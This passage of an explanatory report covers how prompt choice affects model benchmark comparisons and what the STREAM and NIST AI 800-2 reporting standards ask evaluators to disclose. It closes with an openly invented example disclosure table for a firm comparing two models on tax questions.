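The MMLU data also show that prompts aren't always the main source of uncertainty. Averaged over all 57 subjects, Llama 3 70B Instruct came first with every template, although scores within a subject typically varied by around ten points. Neuhof and Benjamini reanalyzed the results for all 15 models. The ranking was almost completely clear when they treated the prompts as a sample from a larger set, but it was less certain when they treated the subjects that way, and any of three models could have been fourth. For layout changes, at least, an evaluator with a broad benchmark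 may gain more from adding subjects than from adding prompts.

### What reporting standards ask for

Readers can judge a comparison only if the evaluator reports how it was done. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, drew on advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Besides details of any human baseline, it asks developers to report:

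- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were active
- the elicitation techniques, in sufficient detail
- representative statistics such as the mean or maximum, with the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty
- results under alternative conditions
- what findings would have proved their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered these in advance

Some details could help an attacker. The standard recommends that developers leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body.

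STREAM covers only the quality of the report, so a developer who tried one hasty prompt could comply by describing it accurately. That would still be an improvement, because readers would know that a low score proved little.

NIST's voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers a wider range of tests. The agency released it in January 2026 as a draft for public comment. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators document their settings, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It also suggests reporting results for individual questions and, as an emerging practice, releasing transcripts.

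The draft acknowledges that a statistical analysis may leave out the prompt's format, even though changing the format "may introduce random or systematic variations". The Princeton researchers want NIST to have evaluators measure this variation by rewording prompts and running each task several times. In their own tests of 14 models, they ran each task five times and found that newer models had improved much more in accuracy than in reliability.

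The International Network's guidance, which builds on NIST's draft, comes closest to preventing undisclosed selection. It tells evaluators to record every change to a prompt, with the reason for it and its effect on the results, as well as the settings they discarded. It also describes preregistration as best practice, in which evaluators review and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they start working with the model.

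Neither the Network's guidance nor STREAM's summary checklist covers who wrote the prompts or how many hours they spent on each model. Both matter in a comparison between rivals, so the firm should add them.

### A disclosure statement

The firm could publish its comparison with a statement like this one, in which all the details are invented.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | With prompts by the firm's staff, model A answers more tax questions correctly than model B. The smallest lead that matters is two points. |
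| Registration | Plan filed March 2. Prompts frozen March 20. Held-out tests run March 23 and 24. |
| Models | Exact versions and providers listed in the log. Default reasoning setting, 8,000-token limit, no tools, one attempt per question. |
| Authors | Ten employees, chosen at random from 60 volunteers. Four had used A before, three had used B, and three had used neither. |
| Budget | Eight hours and $50 of computation per author for each model. Total use: 76 hours and $410 for A, 78 hours and $395 for B. |
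| Prompts | Two per author for each model. Authors tried 231 drafts for A and 224 for B, all in the log. Each author chose which to submit, using development questions only. |
| Questions | 300 for development and 1,400 held out. Outside tax advisers wrote them and kept the held-out set until March 23. |
| Scoring | Software compared the final answer with the key. A tax adviser checked 200 replies and disagreed with the software on three. |
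| Main result | A 78.0%, B 74.0%. Lead of 4.0 points, standard error 1.9, 95% interval 0.3 to 7.7. |
| Results by author | A led with eight of the ten authors. Its lead ranged from −3 to 11 points. |
| Other conditions run | One plain prompt for both models: A 71%, B 70%. A with B's prompts: 75%. B with A's prompts: 73%. |
| Faulty prompts | One prompt for B omitted the answer format. The main result includes it, as planned. Without that pair, A's lead is 3.7 points. |
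| Interests | The firm already pays for A. Neither developer saw the plan, the prompts or the questions. |
| Limits | The interval includes leads too small to matter to the firm. The test did not cover audits, tools or prompts written by clients. |
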